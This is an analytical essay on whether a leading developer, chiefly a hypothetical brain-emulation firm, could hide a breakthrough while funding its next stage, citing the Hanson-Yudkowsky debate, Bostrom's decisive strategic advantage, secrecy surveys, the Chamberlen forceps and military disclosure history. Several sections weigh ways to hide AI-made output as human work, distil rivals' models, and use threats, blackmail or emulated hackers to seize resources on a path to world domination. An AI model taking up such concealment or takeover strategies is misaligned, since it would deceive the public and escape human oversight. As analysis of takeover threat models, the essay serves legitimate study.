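# Keeping a technological lead secret while paying for the next stage

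## What exactly would have to stay secret, and for how long?

A technological lead is the distance between the most advanced developer of a technology and its nearest rival. Leads are often expensive to extend, and a developer that has made a breakthrough may still lack the money, hardware or skilled people for the next stage of development. To get them, it can sell the new technology, look for a backer, or use the technology to coerce somebody, but any of these may reveal to rivals that there is something worth copying. Industrial economics and military history are both relevant to whether the developer can collect what it needs before rivals catch up. People who think about advanced AI have argued over this question for nearly two decades.

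That argument became concrete in November 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson was debating the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. They disagreed about whether one AI project could improve itself so fast that it would end up running the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts, along with contributions by two guests, Carl Shulman and James Miller. On 22 November Hanson described a world in which a firm builds the first working brain emulation, and Shulman replied the same day.

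Brain emulation is software that copies a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Armstrong and Sotala, who sort predictions about AI by type, describe the plan as scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer. Nobody has done this with a human brain. If somebody emulated an engineer, the owner of the file could run it on a faster machine, or run a thousand copies for as long as there were enough computers.

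The first emulation would probably be a commercial disappointment. Hanson pointed out that an emulation that cost more to run than any human wage would have little direct value, whereas exclusive rights to one cheaper than most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. Miller roughly estimated that a group with $300 million could rent about $3 billion worth of off-peak hardware for a thousand hours, enough to show that emulation works, perhaps at a tenth of human speed. The firm would still have no product, and it would need vastly more computers than it owns to reach the next stage, a much cheaper emulation.

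### Hanson's leaks and Shulman's hardware

Hanson thought the firm would have competitors very soon. Once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. Most would fail within a decade, and their failures would show the others what to avoid. When one group succeeded, its competitors could be far behind only if there were many very different routes to emulation, so that each had to retool before copying the winner. Hanson could not imagine that many routes, and he expected enormous investment once the news got out, so he found it hard to see how the leader could be "much more than a year ahead". That figure is a judgement with no data behind it, and it depends partly on the news getting out.

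From there, in Hanson's account, most of the work is cutting costs through many small improvements. Some group starts selling as soon as its emulations cost less than the wages of a profession, because the revenue is too attractive to turn down even though selling leads to more leaks. Different groups may be the first to emulate, the first to sell, and the first to get costs very low.

Ten days earlier, Hanson had described an imaginary company called UberTool. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main inventions to itself, using them to build better tools for its own developers, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hoarding means keeping discoveries in-house like this instead of selling, licensing or publishing them. The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand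 computer professionals in 1968 and lost most of its funding a few years later. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Engelbart's case shows that a small team with the right ideas can stall, but because he demonstrated his work publicly, it doesn't show how long a hoarded lead would last.

Shulman began with labour. Once the project can run a copy of its own best engineer for less than an engineer's wage, it has no reason to hire outsiders or to collaborate with competitors. Hardware becomes the only scarce input. A few thousand people, many of them mediocre, had been making good progress; with a large share of a nation's server farms the project could run many millions of excellent ones. (He added a growth equation in which a bigger stock of hardware turns slow improvement into an explosion.)

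The project would still need hardware, which a state could assign to it. Shulman wrote in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008) that a firm without state backing should expect governments to expropriate the technology under national security laws if they found out about it. The firm could work quietly by selling what emulated workers produced without naming the source, or by secretly approaching a few dozen billionaires and chief executives. To convince them, it could produce a complex original text as soon as they asked for one, though any chatbot could pass that test today.

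Shulman and Hanson disagreed less about secrecy than about what a leader could do with a head start of months or a year. Shulman thought that organisations quite commonly keep technical secrets for at least a few months, citing Google and the hedge fund Renaissance. Hanson replied that he had never denied this; his claim was that human projects leak far more to each other than humans ever leaked to chimpanzees. He also argued that wealth doesn't make anyone especially good at finding more of it, since everyone else with money can invest in research too. Shulman answered that a leader who alone knows a cheap design gets far more research out of each dollar.

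Miller, an economist, then made the best point on Hanson's side. He argued that a rival with a worse design can raise all the money it wants on the capital markets if investors expect it to profit eventually. Shulman accepted this only where lenders can count on repayment and nobody expropriates the borrower. The investors must also believe that a cheap emulation is possible, and the leader's success, once they hear of it, is the best evidence that it is.

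Hanson's case is weaker against governments than against firms. A commenter on his restatement, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), objected that some states start with a large portion of the world's research resources and keep secrets better than companies do. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon four years after the United States did, and four years would be a very long time for a state with working emulations. According to the commenter, Hanson had separately answered that governments are too stupid to notice such a technology before it radically changes the world.

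### The existence secret and the method secret

A leader has two secrets to keep. The existence secret is that the technology works, and how powerful it is. The method secret is how it works and how to build it.

A company can keep its method secret even when everyone knows the technology exists. Anyone who uses a web search engine learns that it exists and can judge how good it is, while the ranking code stays on the company's own servers. Yudkowsky noted during the 2008 exchange that many information companies keep their source code private and sell services or products instead. But a company can't keep the technology's existence secret from a rival who has stolen the design, because that rival knows it works.

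The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar distinction for AI in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), treating openness about capabilities separately from openness about source code or science. He also observes that copying an idea takes time and effort, so its originator may have a temporary monopoly even without secrecy. The bare fact that a market-moving technology has become feasible is also valuable, since whoever learns it first can trade on it.

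Hanson's scenario suggests that hiding the existence of a working emulation is at least as important as hiding the method. Before anyone has succeeded, he wrote, no group of investors able to direct a trillion dollars would believe in the project, because too many clever-sounding people are making crazy claims. That doubt protects a leader better than security measures do, but evidence of a single working emulation would remove it. Miller expected governments to devote trillions to crash programmes as soon as it became obvious that emulations would one day be cheap, years before emulations mattered to the economy. Governments could start these programmes without knowing how the first project's emulation works.

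Exposure is the moment when capable rivals learn both that the technology works and what it can do. A rumour may not reveal both. If rivals hear that a firm has an emulation but think it is slow, costly and of little practical use, the firm has still kept the more valuable half of the existence secret, which is what the emulation can do.

### Four ways to get the computers

The firm can get what it needs for the next stage by selling something, persuading somebody to give, taking, or making its own. All four methods appear in the posts and comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky collected. Hanson described firms that sell emulations to employers. Shulman imagined gifts from a state with server farms or from a billionaire who likes the project's aims. He also imagined a national project taking resources by putting emulations in charge of military robots and, on a smaller scale, listed blackmail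 and threats among the ways to win a billionaire over. Finally, he suggested that a project could make its own resources with automated nanotechnology factories, which build with extremely small machinery. These might exploit idle minerals and energy on Earth and in the solar system while doubling in number in less than a week.

Selling and taking both reveal something to other people. A buyer has to see something of what she is paying for, and a victim has no reason to give in unless he believes the weapon exists. What they see may still mislead them. A customer of Shulman's anonymous website would see music and computer games, but no emulations.

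A leader funded by a gift has to tell only the giver about its lead, and one that makes its own hardware doesn't have to tell any outsider. Either the gift or the hardware effort can still attract attention because of its size. A gift from a state carries a further risk, because a government that knows enough to help also knows enough to take over the project. Shulman thought that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would nationalise the firm.

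### How long is long enough

After a breakthrough, the leader gathers resources for the next stage. Once the breakthrough is exposed, rivals begin to catch up. Catch-up time is the time from exposure until a rival has an equivalent technology. In the simplest case, the leader has to keep the breakthrough's existence secret for as long as the next stage takes, minus the catch-up time. If the next stage takes thirty months and rivals need twelve months to catch up, the leader must stay hidden for the first eighteen. If the next stage takes only nine months, the leader could announce the breakthrough on the first day and still reach the next stage first.

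The subtraction overstates the leader's advantage in two ways. First, it leaves out rivals that were already close. In a field with dozens of projects, secrecy does nothing to delay one that was eight months from succeeding on its own. Second, it assumes that the method stays secret throughout. An emulation is software, so a thief who copies the file has the product itself and needs only computers to run it on.

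The leader also faces a trade-off within the thirty months. More resources shorten the next stage, but getting them through large sales or a large seizure is likely to expose the lead sooner. A leader that gathers resources slowly enough to escape notice may use up its lead.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The most a lead could give its holder is what Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Whether a technology is sufficient depends on its surroundings. The forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* (2023) notes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

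Bostrom argued that the likelihood of such an advantage depends on how long the transition to much greater capability takes and how far apart the leading projects are. Past technology races suggest a gap of a few months to a few years. If the transition takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, but if it takes weeks, the leader could finish before the runner-up begins.

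How much a three-month lead matters depends on how fast capability grows. Suppose two projects grow at the same rate, three months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 19% ahead. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times. Bostrom also argued that when growth accelerates, a second project may start its own rise before the first has finished and still be hopelessly behind when the first finishes.

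This assumes that the follower gets nothing from the leader. Bostrom knew that regulation, expropriation and the diffusion of ideas could shrink the gap, and Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissent to Grace's guide, thought diffusion would usually outweigh the leader's advantage. He argued that a technology is useful in proportion to the scale of its deployment, so a small group normally sells or leases it, and the rest of the world then does further research faster than the group can. To outcompete everyone else, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. A commenter objected that the team need not match the world economy if it could match the world's militaries. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold rise would still leave it smaller than those militaries.

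Whether an early lead would last is still disputed for artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. RAND, an American research organisation, describes one camp that expects rivals to invest and imitate until the lead erodes, and another that thinks the leader might entrench itself permanently. RAND says both camps often rely on intuition.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to show that the second view holds without Bostrom's condition about speed. He later found a big mistake in the argument and reworked it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. In the reworked version, one corporation could hoard its ideas through a gradual transition because it would need to for only a few years or even months. He lists hoarding as something that can lengthen a lead, because only the hoarder can use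 the ideas, but also shorten it, because the hoarder forgoes the income from selling them and a competitor that did sell may overtake it.

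## What do rivals learn when the technology or its output is sold?

Kokotajlo's hoarder gives up the income from selling its ideas, but a leader can earn money from a discovery without handing it over. The owner of the first brain emulation could make money in four ways, each revealing less to rivals than the one before. It could sell copies of the file. It could keep the file on its own machines and charge clients for an emulated engineer's time. It could sell only the designs and novels that its emulations produce, and say where they came from. Or it could sell those works and let buyers assume that people made them.

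A rival can test how well something performs, look up its price, estimate how much the seller supplies, and sometimes take it apart.

| What the firm sells | Performance | Price | Quantity | Physical inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The device | Rivals can test it as often as they like, on any task | Sets an upper limit on the cost of making one | Shows the size of the market and of the factory | Shows whatever the parts or the code give away |
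| A service on the seller's premises | Rivals can test it for as long as the seller accepts them as customers | Sets an upper limit on the cost of running it | Rivals have to guess total use | Shows only what reaches the customer |
| Finished output, origin stated | Rivals see only the examples that the seller chose to release | Sets an upper limit on the cost of one item | Gives a rough idea of speed | Shows the item but not the tool |
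| Finished output, origin hidden | Rivals may credit good work to talented people | Looks odd only if it is very low | Looks odd if a small staff supplies a great deal | Shows the item, with any traces the tool left on it |

Price is especially revealing for brain emulation. If a firm offers an emulated accountant for half an accountant's salary, rivals can infer that emulation now costs less than wages, unless the firm is selling at a loss. In Hanson's scenario, that fact is worth trillions of dollars. The firm could hide how far its costs have fallen by charging nearly a full salary, but it would then attract fewer clients.

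### Selling the device itself

Anyone who buys a device can try to reverse engineer it, which means working out how it is made by examining it or its behaviour. Owning the device may not be enough, since rivals still haven't copied the advanced chip-making machines that are sold openly. An emulation gives its seller less protection, because a buyer can copy the file. In one of the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky collected, Hanson wrote that leaks are one of the factors that narrow the best competitor's lead, and that shared standards make it easier for competitors to understand and use what leaks.

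A production process is easier to hide than a product because customers never need to see it. A chemical company can sell a plastic for years without letting anyone into the plant. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) point out that a firm with a new product wants to advertise its advantages and get it into customers' hands, where competitors can look at it too. They add that firms sometimes choose not to patent a process, to avoid disclosing "either the fact or the details of an innovation". Their distinction between the fact and the details is very close to the one between the existence secret and the method secret.

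The same technology can be a product or a process, depending on what its owner sells. An emulation is a product if a firm sells it to employers. If the firm instead keeps the emulation and sells the computer games it writes, the emulation is part of a production process, and the firm can hide it from rivals as a chemical company hides its plant.

### What research managers think secrecy is worth

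Levin and colleagues ran what economists call the Yale survey, which went out in 1983. They asked 650 research managers in 130 lines of business how well different methods protected the competitive advantage of a new process or a new product. The managers answered on a scale from 1, "not at all effective", to 7, "very effective". These were the average scores:

| Method of protection | New processes | New products |
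|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| Patents to prevent copying | 3.52 | 4.33 |
| Lead time | 5.11 | 5.41 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| Sales or service efforts | 4.55 | 5.59 |

Managers rated secrecy above patents for protecting processes but below them for protecting products, which is consistent with processes being easier to hide. They rated lead time, the advantage of being first, above both. In industries where managers rated secrecy highly for processes, they also tended to rate lead time and the learning curve highly. For products, high ratings for lead time went with high ratings for sales and service instead. Keeping a process secret may therefore help a firm stay ahead in a way that keeping a product secret doesn't, although a correlation between opinions is weak evidence for this.

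*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (2013), a reprint of the same article, reports that the managers also rated ways of learning about a competitor's technology. They thought reverse engineering much more useful for learning about products than about processes, and on average they rated independent research the most effective way to learn about both. One manager who tried out the questionnaire said that working out what a competitor had done could also help a firm's own research in other areas. A leader that protects only its method is therefore still exposed, because rivals can do independent research without access to that method, and they have a reason to start as soon as they see the product working.

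The survey ratings are opinions on a scale with no fixed meaning, and managers in the same industry often disagreed. Levin and colleagues surveyed only firms with publicly traded securities, so they largely missed small start-ups. They also asked what was typical in an industry, and the first brain emulation would be atypical.

In *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000) describe the Carnegie Mellon survey, which they sent to 3,240 American industrial laboratories in 1994. They received 1,478 replies. For each method of protection, managers estimated the percentage of their laboratory's innovations over the previous three years that it had protected effectively. For products, secrecy and lead time both scored just over 50%, with no statistically reliable difference between them, and patents came last among the main methods. For processes, secrecy was clearly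 first, followed by manufacturing capabilities and then lead time, and patents scored even lower than they had for products.

Cohen and colleagues say secrecy ranked first for processes because the public sees less of them. Their figures only partly support this. Secrecy scored about the same for products and processes, and it ranked first for processes because lead time and patents scored lower there. Their Carnegie Mellon survey therefore found only that firms with a new process have fewer good alternatives to secrecy, whereas the Yale survey found that secrecy works better for processes than for products.

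Managers counted secrecy as effective for just over 50% of new products, but that isn't the share whose workings stay hidden once customers can buy them and look inside. Cohen and colleagues suggest that firms often depend on secrecy before the launch and turn to patents, marketing and lead time afterwards. Chemical firms sometimes patent some elements of an invention and keep others secret. A manager could count secrecy as effective in either case.

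Secrecy also seems to have become much more popular between the surveys. Among the 33 industries that Cohen and colleagues could compare, it ranked first or second for protecting products in none in 1983 and in 24 in 1994. For processes, the number rose from 12 to 31. The researchers don't know why. In a pilot survey of 236 American firms in 1995, secrecy ranked just behind lead time, which suggests that the change wasn't only due to new wording. However, Japanese managers who answered the same questions at about the same time rated secrecy the least effective of the main methods, so how well a firm can hide a product evidently depends on more than the product itself.

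The share of a firm's innovations that secrecy protects is also a poor guide to how much value it protects. Cohen and colleagues note that secrecy might protect only 10% of a firm's innovations, but those could account for 90% of the value. An average over thousands of minor improvements is therefore of little use to a leader with one breakthrough.

### Selling a service: the Chamberlen forceps

When a firm sells a service and keeps the device that provides it, customers learn that the device works and roughly how well, but they can't take it apart. One family made a living this way for about a century with a tool that any competent metalworker could have copied after a good look at it.

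Obstetric forceps have two curved blades that grip a baby's head so that an attendant can deliver the baby in a difficult birth. According to the Science Museum Group's *Chamberlen-type obstetrical forceps*, the inventor was probably Peter Chamberlen the Elder, who died in 1631. His family became famous for handling difficult births and kept the forceps secret for over 100 years.

They worked in their customers' homes, so they had to hide the tool there. According to a University of Houston account, they carried it to births in an ornate box. Case Western Reserve University repeats reports that they blindfolded the patient, sent everyone else out, and used noisemakers and clappers to thwart anyone listening at the door. Such stories are often embellished, but the precautions made sense because a mother could know that she had survived a dangerous birth without learning whether a tool or the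 doctor's skill had saved her.

Hugh Chamberlen, a later member of the family, tried to sell the secret method. According to Phillips's *Men-Midwives of the past*, he went to Paris in 1670 and tried to deliver the baby of a patient of François Mauriceau, the leading obstetrician of the time. The patient was a dwarf with rickets. Hugh failed, fatally ruptured her uterus, and quickly left France.

Two years later he published an English translation of Mauriceau's textbook. In the preface he criticised the usual practice of dragging a baby out with hooks and mentioned his family's own method, but he wouldn't describe it. Mamamia, an Australian website, quotes his explanation that he could not publish it "without injury to them", meaning the relatives who shared the secret. Phillips says Chamberlen then acquired a large practice and made a great fortune. From 1672, anyone who read the preface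 could know that the Chamberlens claimed to have something better than hooks, which worked as an advertisement while the family kept the design secret.

The Chamberlen family tried several other buyers. Robert Gooch's *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery* includes a letter describing papers from the old family house, among them a petition to the House of Commons hinting that the owner would disclose his method for a sum of money. In the 1680s the family tried to get a patent and to sell the information to other English practitioners, but failed at both. According to the Science Museum Group, Hugh is supposed to have sold the secret to the Dutch obstetrician Hendrik van Roonhuysen in 1692. If he did, the new owners kept it secret. A 1782 notice of Herbiniaux's *A Treatise on Different Laborious Deliveries and on Polypi of the Uterus* remarks on how profitable Roonhuysen's instrument had been,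 for nearly a century, to the few who shared in it. That instrument was a lever, and the Chamberlens owned forceps as well as levers, so Hugh may not have sold him everything.

The secret got out gradually. According to the Case Western account, the design had leaked before Hugh sold it. A review of *The Principles and Practice of Obstetric Medicine* argues that a practitioner named Drinkwater had forceps well before 1725, the date usually given for his, and that another, Dusée, had used and improved his own before a description appeared in 1733. That year the surgeon Edmund Chapman published what he could discover of the Chamberlens' methods. Forceps were common knowledge by the end of the 1730s.

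The earliest evidence that the family had the forceps points to about 1630, a little over a hundred years before Chapman's book. Some accounts say the secret lasted nearly two centuries, but the dates don't support that. Accounts of the hiding place also conflict. Hektoen International, a medical humanities journal, reports that five pairs of forceps were found in 1813 under the floorboards of Peter the Elder's home. But the gravestone that Gooch's correspondent describes gives a birth year of 1601, which fits Peter the Elder's nephew, a third Peter Chamberlen.

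Nobody recorded why the design took so long to get out, but the story suggests several likely reasons. Only relatives knew it, and their income depended on it. Rivals could not learn the design by examining a baby delivered with the forceps. Mauriceau, the rival best placed to copy them, had watched Hugh fail with them, so he had good reason to think they weren't worth copying. A failed demonstration can protect an existence secret, but this one killed the patient, so it is not something a leader should plan.

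The family also stayed small, and a few doctors can attend only so many births. When Hugh wanted a large sum at once, he had to offer the secret itself, which meant proving to a buyer that it worked. Even inventors with patents find this kind of sale difficult. The managers in the Yale survey rated patents less effective for earning royalties than for preventing copying, which Levin and colleagues took as a sign that licensing deals are hard to arrange.

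### Selling answers from a computer

With software, a small group can serve any number of customers. The computer engineer Wei Dai, replying to Kokotajlo's 2019 argument, suggested that an AI company under pressure to make a profit could sell AI services without releasing any hardware or software that people could copy. He noted that Google already made money from its search algorithms this way. He suggested the company could also add controls to stop customers from using the service for AI research. Kokotajlo agreed that any company able to charge for a technology without revealing how to build it would obviously do so.

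A rival can open an account and test such a service for a few dollars, and can keep testing until the seller recognises it. If the seller holds back its best system and offers a weaker one, rivals learn only a lower limit on what the seller can do. The ban on AI research is hard to enforce because much of that research looks like ordinary programming.

A rival can also learn from a model's answers. In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to another developer's model, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. If an answer costs one cent, ten million answers cost $100,000, far less than the cost of training a leading model from scratch. The rival can choose questions in the areas where its own model is weakest. If the service shows the model's reasoning, the rival can train on that too.

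Distillation transfers behaviour on the kinds of questions the rival asked. The rival doesn't get the leader's model file, training data, or whatever design makes the leader's model cheap to run. It also needs a fairly capable model of its own and enough computers to train it. On unfamiliar problems, the copy may do much worse than the original. The rival has to repeat the process whenever the leader releases something better, so distillation alone is more likely to keep it close behind than to put it in front. But a copy that is nearly as good and much cheaper can still take customers whose payments the leader was relying on to fund its next stage.

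The seller can make distillation harder by limiting how much each account uses, looking for suspicious patterns, and hiding the model's working, though these measures make the service somewhat worse for honest customers. Distillation is hardest to prevent when a service has too many users to review individually. A firm that rented an emulated engineer to six clients would notice if one of them asked ten million questions. Even if it didn't, training a program on the engineer's replies wouldn't help a rival learn to scan a brain.

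### Selling finished work and saying where it came from

The firm could sell only its emulations' work, labelled honestly, and let nobody question the emulations themselves. A rival who buys an engineering design can examine it in detail, but he can't ask for another on a subject of his choice. He doesn't know how many failed designs the firm threw away, or how many human engineers corrected this one. He learns that the technology can produce at least this much. The design may have cost the firm far less than its price or, if the firm is showing off, far more.

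Rivals may also not believe the label, since a printed claim of origin is weak evidence against the doubt Hanson expected. Hugh Chamberlen said in print that his family had a secret method, and sixty years passed before a rival published one. But buyers share these doubts. To charge more for work done by emulations, the leading firm has to prove that emulations did it, and that proof will also convince its rivals.

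### Selling finished work and hiding where it came from

In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman took the disguise further. Hanson had warned that emulations might need months or years to win regulatory approval and public acceptance. Shulman replied that many goods go straight to consumers across national borders. Emulations could make music, games, books and other art, which the project could sell through the website of an existing company bought for the purpose. Sales would cover the cost of running the emulations, and the rest would fund self-improvement. As costs fell, emulations could also earn money by talking to customers over internet phone lines (his example was phone sex), while the software stayed on the project's machines.

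The phone lines seem like the weaker idea because an editor can check a book before it is published, while an emulation could reveal what it is during any live conversation. In the 2008 debate, Hanson doubted that early emulations would be especially loyal, since a profit-seeking firm would choose whom to scan based on their sanity and ability to earn high wages.

The company running Shulman's website would have to hide the unusual quality, speed and low cost of its work. Shulman wanted the work to be of "extraordinary quality", which makes the disguise harder, because people who love a book want to meet its author. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a person does a year's work in under nine hours, but the company can easily conceal this by waiting months to publish the novel. Low cost is also easy to conceal if the company charges the usual price, since the unusual profits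 would be visible mainly to accountants, banks and tax officials.

The remaining clue is the quantity of output, which the company can't limit without losing revenue. No fixed number of books or games would reveal the secret. A reasonable test is whether the company's visible staff could have produced what it sells. If it buys a games studio with 500 employees, and a successful studio earns $300,000 a year per employee, it can take in $150 million a year without surprising anyone. Even if nearly all of that were profit, the project would need twenty years to collect $3 billion, about the value of the hardware that Miller imagined renting for the first demonstration. Ten studios could do it in two years, but that would give managers at all ten reason to question who was writing their games.

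These figures are invented, and a studio could have one enormous hit without anybody suspecting an emulation. A seller today would also have cover that didn't exist in 2008, because people already suspect AI of producing a lot of cheap writing and music and might not take a flood of it as a sign of anything new. Still, the sums are small compared with the cost of what Shulman wanted them to pay for, a significant share of all the hardware then available. The website could plausibly pay for a research team and a modest number of servers, but it could hardly buy a large share of the world's computers and remain an ordinary website.

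### Whether the revenue is worth the exposure

Hanson didn't expect firms to bother with disguises, because he thought the revenue from open sales "would likely be irresistible" despite the leaks. Shulman answered that this depends on what the owner would lose by selling. A chief executive has only a weak profit motive to release emulations if he expects them to upset the economic system in which he would spend his profits. The only state with emulations could use them to disarm others, but releasing the information would give other states and groups the same opportunity.

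Both arguments depend on how close the other projects are. If the runner-up is three months away, the monopoly is about to end anyway and the owner may as well take the money, but waiting is worth much more if the runner-up is five years away. For Hanson to be right, only one group has to sell early. When several groups have working emulations, the first to sell exposes the technology for all of them, and the others have given up revenue to protect a secret that no longer exists.

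Selling openly can also get a firm to the next stage faster than selling in secret. Suppose open sales of emulations would bring in $50 billion a year, and the next stage costs $3 billion and takes nine months. The firm would have the money in about three weeks and finish in under ten months, while rivals would need twelve months to catch up. If it instead sold games in secret through one studio, it would need more than nineteen years to save the $3 billion. But if the next stage took thirty months, an open sale would give rivals time to catch up long before the firm finished.

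## What do rivals learn when the technology is used to threaten or to fight?

A leader that uses threats to get money or computers has to reveal more than a firm that sells novels written by an emulation. The firm doesn't have to tell customers who wrote the novels, but the leader's victims won't comply if it seems harmless. Coercion may still be tempting because it could be faster. A frightened government could turn over its server farms in a week, whereas a firm paying market prices for the same machines might need years of revenue.

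Victims also react differently from customers. A reader may not mind learning that an emulation wrote his favourite novel, but a government that learns somebody can switch off its power stations will have its best engineers work out how, and will probably warn its allies.

### Why targets don't believe announcements

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states with sensible leaders fight, since war destroys things they could have divided between them. In his example, two states bargain over $100. If they go to war, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

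If one state has a secret weapon that makes victory certain, war is worth $80 to it, so it won't settle for less. The other state still thinks its chances are even and holds out for $30. No division of $100 satisfies both, so they fight. If the second state knew about the weapon, it would give up the entire $100 rather than lose the money anyway and pay for a war. Secrecy costs the weapon's owner up to $20, because it nets $80 by fighting but could have received as much as $100 without a war.

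The owner can't solve this by announcing that it has a secret weapon, because a state without one would also like the $100 and can make the same claim. Fearon shows that claims involving no expense or risk carry no information, because weak states would also claim to be strong if doing so brought better terms. A message is informative only if a weaker state would hesitate to send it, perhaps because it is expensive or carries a real risk of war.

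Fearon's example of hidden strength is Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, so they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. He had much better intelligence about Russian forces than the Russians had about his, and he knew how much a decade of reform had improved the Japanese army. Japan's government would have accepted a compromise, but the Russians had no reason to believe its claims about its own troops, and explaining how it planned to win might have ruined the plan. Japan went to war instead. Fearon concedes that nobody had fully worked out the theory of why states hide their strength, as opposed to their willingness to fight, but the case fits his argument well.

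A firm with a working emulation would meet more disbelief than Japan did. Everyone in 1904 knew that Japan had an army.

Showing a weapon is more convincing than describing it, but people fake demonstrations too. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken 2020), a report for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, gives two examples. At the 1955 Aviation Day parade, the Soviet air force flew its few M-4 bombers past in a way that made them look like a large fleet. In 1983 and 1984, the United States tested an interceptor for ballistic missiles. The test directors planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, but in the first three tests it did not come close enough. For the fourth test, they illuminated the target to make it easier to find, and officials reported a success. It is hard to tell how much the rigged test achieved, because Soviet leaders already took American missile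 defence seriously for other reasons.

A careful target will want to choose the test conditions or see a result that nobody could stage, which gives the leader less control over what the target learns. To prove that it can break into any computer, the leader might have to break into one that the target picked, and the target's engineers would record everything that happened on it.

### What a capability loses when others see it

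George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, said that "There's no deterrence in a black program", meaning a secret one. The film *Dr. Strangelove* satirizes this with a Soviet machine that will destroy all life on Earth if anyone attacks, which the Soviets haven't told anyone about. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, point out that the Soviets could easily have announced the machine, because it would have worked just as well. A new tank also works after the enemy has read about it. Other capabilities, which Green and Long call clandestine, may stop working as soon as the enemy knows about them, because they depend on a weakness that the enemy can repair.

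In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines. It kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. They did so after a spy ring told them their submarines could be tracked, and the United States needed years to recover some of the tracking ability it had lost.

States sometimes reveal secret capabilities on purpose. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and Long argue that a state is more likely to do so if it could duplicate the capability and if it doubts that its opponent can respond. Their earlier essay gives an example of concealment and one of disclosure. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States found a way to interfere with Soviet military command systems in the early 1980s, including those for nuclear weapons. It told nobody, apparently because the Soviets could have fixed the weakness fairly easily. But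 in 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to expose Moscow's lies about the attack. The Americans had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defence forces would probably have resisted an expensive overhaul of their communications.

A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145*, suggests that a navy could show that it can hit ships from a certain distance while keeping the technical details secret. The United States kept its method secret in this way with stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar. Mahnken records that the American press reported the research in 1975 and the defence secretary confirmed it in 1980. The first stealth fighter, the F-117, entered service in 1983, and the Pentagon admitted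 that it existed in 1988. The Soviets therefore knew for years that stealth was possible, but in 1985 American intelligence still expected their air defences to remain vulnerable for at least another decade.

Green and Long argue that the Soviets were slow to respond to stealth partly because of deception, since the Pentagon apparently fed false details about the technology to Soviet spies. Their evidence comes largely from one of the people who ran the campaign. Mahnken's account suggests another explanation. The Soviet air defence system was enormous and expensive to replace, its sensors had built-in limits, and new Soviet weapons took about ten years to develop. The Soviets might have been just as slow with accurate information.

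An emulation, like a tank and unlike a tapped telephone, stays useful after rivals learn of it. An emulated engineer works just as well once he is known, so the leader loses only its secrecy. An emulated hacker's tools, however, are clandestine capabilities, because each break-in relies on a flaw that the victim can repair. The leader can accept losing one of these tools if its emulations soon find another flaw and the victim blames ordinary criminals.

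Mahnken lists five things to consider before revealing a capability: how much the competitor cares about it, how the competitor's bureaucracy will react, how fast the competitor can counter it, how much effort that will take, and how quickly the owner can take its next step. States with many follow-up options can disclose more safely, while those with few should keep their capabilities secret. By the last of these tests, a leader that can't pay for its next stage is badly placed to make threats, even though it has the strongest motive to make them.

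A convincing threat can also cause the war the leader hoped to avoid, because the target learns from it that the leader may soon be much stronger. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. The leader can't bind itself to modest demands later, so the target may do better by fighting early. Suppose they dispute an income of $1 billion a year, each values next year's money at 90% of this year's, and a war would cost the target $2 billion. The income is worth $10 billion in total. With an even chance of winning today, the target values war at $3 billion. If its chance will drop to 10% next year, fighting then will be worth less than nothing, so the leader will be able to take everything. If the target waits, it keeps at most this year's $1 billion, so it should fight now or find a cheaper way to stop the leader, such as sabotage.

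### Open battle

A leader that only threatens to use the technology has some control over what the target sees, but once the technology is used in battle, the enemy, its allies and every foreign intelligence service can watch. A single use, at Hiroshima, revealed the atomic bomb to the world, and the Soviet Union then sped up its own project.

American leaders have worried about this with much smaller weapons. Mahnken reports that the United States nearly used the F-117 against Libya in 1986, but the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, was reluctant to reveal it. The United States unveiled the aircraft in 1988 and used it extensively against Iraq in 1991. In 1999 a Serbian missile unit shot one down, giving foreign engineers their first wreck to examine, 24 years after the first press reports. Serbia reportedly gave pieces to Russia, whose scientists wanted to improve their air defences.

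A battle can reveal the method, depending on what the leader sends to it. If drones carry the emulations on board, the enemy could recover a copy of the file from a single crash. The enemy would collect only broken drones if the emulations directed them from a computer at home.

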